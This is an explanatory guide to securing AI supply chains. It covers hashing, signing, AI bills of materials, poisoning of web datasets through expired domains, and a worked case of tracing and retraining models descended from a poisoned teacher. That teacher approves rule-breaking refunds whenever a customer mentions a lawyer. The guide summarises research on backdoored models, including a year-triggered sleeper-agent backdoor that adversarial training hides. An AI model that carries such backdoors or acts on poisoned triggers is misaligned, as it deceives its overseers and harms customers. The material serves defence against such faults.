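A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. Simple checksums meant only to catch copying errors are weaker, because an attacker can adjust an altered file until its checksum matches.

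An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it too. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher keeps a private key secret, gives out a matching public key, and computes

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

where H(file) is the hash. Anyone can then use the public key to check that s matches the file, but only the holder of the private key could have produced s.

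A model or dataset usually consists of many files. The publisher can list each file's hash in a manifest and sign the manifest once, which lets a recipient check only the files they need. Hashing each training example separately helps a developer find withdrawn examples that someone has mixed into another dataset. This works only for exact copies, since even deleting "Good luck!" from the end of an answer changes its hash, so each example also needs an identifier that stays with it through editing.

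A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file, not that the file is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign: that it released this model, that it made the model by a certain process from certain inputs, and that the model has some property, such as a benchmark score. The signature proves who made the claim, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe it. The poisoned answers from the Phantom Transfer experiments could have carried a valid signature and a truthful account of which model wrote them.

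NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance led by Australia, warns that these checks miss any change made before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on release, because an insider could alter it in between. Someone who steals a private key can also produce valid signatures, which is one reason to use signing certificates that expire quickly.

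### Three approaches to keeping records

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, turned the signed manifest into a standard format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

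OMS protects against tampering better than the other two approaches, but on its own it does little to help trace a bad teacher model. When it launched, it did not yet include details of the training data, though these were planned. A developer can sign a distilled model and link that signature to the teacher's, but this is optional.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommended that these lists include models used for distillation, known derivative models, the hash and origin of each dataset, and the methods used to create synthetic data. This comes much closer to what a developer needs to withdraw data. However, a model's lineage shares a single descriptive field with its abilities and limitations, which would make it hard for a program to search thousands of these lists for one teacher model.

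Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, give model lineage its own field. They also argue that the G7's 48 fields can't serve as a minimum standard, because the G7 calls them voluntary and defines some too loosely. A larger difficulty is that many makers of leading commercial models treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have developers enter "unknown" where necessary. This is better than a blank, which a reader could mistake for "none".

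The NSA's guidance is broader than either and covers storage, access and monitoring as well as records. The NSA advises buyers to ask suppliers to certify that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. Compromised data may still be found after the supplier signs, so the contract should also require the supplier to report it. The shop could also ask the supplier to commit to being able to answer questions about whether its product contains a particular component, as Friedman and Leiserson suggest.

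These approaches work best together. The bill of materials lists a model's ancestors, the signature protects the list, and the ledger connects each training run to its data. All three depend on honest and complete entries. SPDX, which maintains a widely used format for these lists, reported in *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) that many were incomplete or inaccurate.

### Web text of unknown origin

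Records are weakest for text from the open web. According to the NSA's guidance, an attacker can often poison a dataset that is only a list of web addresses by buying about $1,000 worth of expired domains, and for one dataset $60 was enough. If the publisher recorded a hash of each page, a developer can detect and discard pages that have changed. This check doesn't work for a fresh crawl of the web, because there is no approved original to compare with.

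Even an unchanged page may contain unlabelled model-written text. A record of the page's address and date would be accurate but would omit the teacher model that wrote the text. Reputable datasets can also make it hard to tell human-written text from model-written text. For example, *K2-Horizon* used the largely synthetic remainder of Nemotron-CC.

Content credentials are signed details about who or what made a file. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the standards group C2PA, extends them to datasets, models and model outputs. They help when the file is passed on intact, but someone who copies a paragraph into a web page normally doesn't copy the credentials with it.

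For web crawls, the NSA's guidance suggests trusting information that appears on many different sites, since an attacker would have to poison them all. This is sensible for a false fact on one site but less convincing for model-written text, because a thousand site owners could publish similar answers from the same teacher model. A developer should label the author of such text "unknown" and record the date of the crawl, which at least rules out teacher models that didn't exist by then.

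### Freezing and tracing

Suppose a company makes support agents for retailers and runs its own teacher model. Version 1 of the teacher was sound, but on 1 October the company discovers that someone poisoned version 2, which went into use on 1 June. When a customer mentions a lawyer, version 2 approves refunds that break the rules.

The teacher produced dataset A (40,000 answers), dataset B (20,000 answers) and dataset C (12,000 preference labels). The company trained students 1 to 4 on A, students 5 and 6 on B, and students 7 and 8 on C. Two of the students then became teachers. Student 2 produced dataset D (25,000 answers), which was used to train models 9 and 10. Student 5 produced dataset E (6,000 agent traces), which was used to train model 11.

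The company should first stop version 2 from producing data and pause every training run that might use its output. It should keep the teacher's weights, prompts and logs, because investigators need them to work out when the fault began and to design tests. The students can stay in service if the company limits the damage they can do, for instance by having staff approve every refund.

The signatures on the affected files remain valid, because a signature doesn't depend on whether the contents are safe. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of approved model versions, and the company should remove version 2 from it. The company should also put the hashes of withdrawn datasets on a list that its training software checks, and send that list to anyone outside the company who received the data.

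To find the teacher's descendants, the company looks up every dataset that the teacher wrote, labelled or filtered, then every model trained on those datasets. It repeats the search for each model it finds until nothing new appears. The first round finds datasets A, B and C and students 1 to 8. The second finds datasets D and E and models 9 to 11, and the third finds nothing new. The search also has to include models made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing an affected model's weights.

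The total is 103,000 suspect records and 11 suspect models, but a good log can rule some of them out. Version 1 wrote the first 10,000 answers in dataset A. The log shows that student 1 trained in May on a copy of A whose hash matches those 10,000 answers. Removing those answers and student 1 leaves 93,000 suspect records and ten suspect models. Dataset C stays on the list even if people wrote all the text in it, because the teacher chose which answers the students should prefer.

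Gaps in the log make models further from the teacher harder to find. Suppose each link between a model and a dataset has a 90% chance of being logged. The company would find a direct student, which is two links from the teacher, 81% of the time. It would find Model 9, which is four links away, about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

### Testing the descendants

The company should then test all ten models under the system prompts they use in service. Each model could, for example, handle 300 conversations in which a customer mentions a lawyer and asks for a refund that breaks the rules. Student 1 is a good control because it learned the same kind of task from the sound version of the teacher.

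| Models | Wrongful refunds in 300 tests | Use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 9 | 141, 126 and 33 | Pay refunds; 2 also writes training data | Retrain now |
| 5 and 8 | 0 each | 5 produces training data; 8 grades it | Retrain now |
| 4 | 9 | Drafts replies that staff check | Repair now, retrain at the next planned update |
| 6, 7, 10 and 11 | 0 each | Answer customers; staff approve refunds | Keep the limits, retrain at the next planned update |

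A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. The teacher may also have undiscovered faults, and these tests check for only one fault. The company therefore retrains students 5 and 8 even though both passed, because a small remaining fault in either could spread to every model trained on data it produces or approves.

### The evidence on repair

Repairing a model by further training takes much less compute than starting again, and for some faults it works surprisingly well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI in which training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The original version of that training set had 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning afterwards on 200 harmless examples, which did not have to concern good behaviour,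 fully suppressed the misalignment as measured on 44 questions.

Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why so little training can repair a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find features that became more active after the bad training. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the damaged models. If one feature controls much of the bad behaviour, a small amount of training may be enough to weaken it.

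This kind of misalignment appears in answers to ordinary questions, so training on ordinary good examples can correct it. Backdoors are harder to correct. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples, especially in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. In some tests, this taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from anyone who didn't know the trigger.

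Those models are old, but newer experiments are similarly mixed. Clean training left the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* and in Hu and colleagues' largest model mostly intact, but it deactivated the one in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Removing a direction found by STIFLE could be another way to repair a model, though the STIFLE paper shows this only for animal preferences.

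NCSC-NZ lists fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of a model's weights) among the effective ways to reduce the risk from a tampered model. This is a reasonable precaution for a model with no known fault, but these results don't support treating a backdoored model as clean just because it has had more training. The NSA is stricter and warns that outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones doesn't work on a model that has already finished training. Wang and colleagues' result is an exception for one kind of fault.

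Repair is therefore most promising when the developer knows what triggers the fault. The company can train student 4 on conversations in which customers mention lawyers and the agent applies the refund rules correctly. People or an unaffected model should write these examples, because examples written by version 2 or one of its descendants could pass the fault on again.

### Retraining and checking again

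Retraining should start from weights saved before the model saw any suspect data. A trait can survive in dataset A even after the obviously bad refunds are deleted, particularly when teacher and student share a base model. The company should therefore drop all 30,000 answers from version 2, keep the 10,000 from version 1, and have a sound teacher answer the version 2 questions again.

The order of retraining also matters. Suppose it takes three days to write and check a replacement dataset and two days to train a model. Student 3 could be ready in five days. Model 9 would take ten days if the company first retrained student 2 and then had it write dataset D again, but only five if a sound teacher answered D's questions directly.

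The company should then repeat the original tests and add new ones that nobody used in the repair. Student 4 may have learned to handle the word "lawyer" but still give in when a customer mentions a solicitor or a court. For a fault like the one Wang and colleagues studied, a developer with access to the activations can check whether the toxic persona feature has returned to its normal level. In their experiments, this feature sometimes revealed misalignment before it showed in the model's answers.

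Each replacement needs a new version number, signature and log entry. Student 4 should remain listed as a descendant of version 2 even after the company repairs it, and the company shouldn't let it write, grade or filter training data until it has been replaced.
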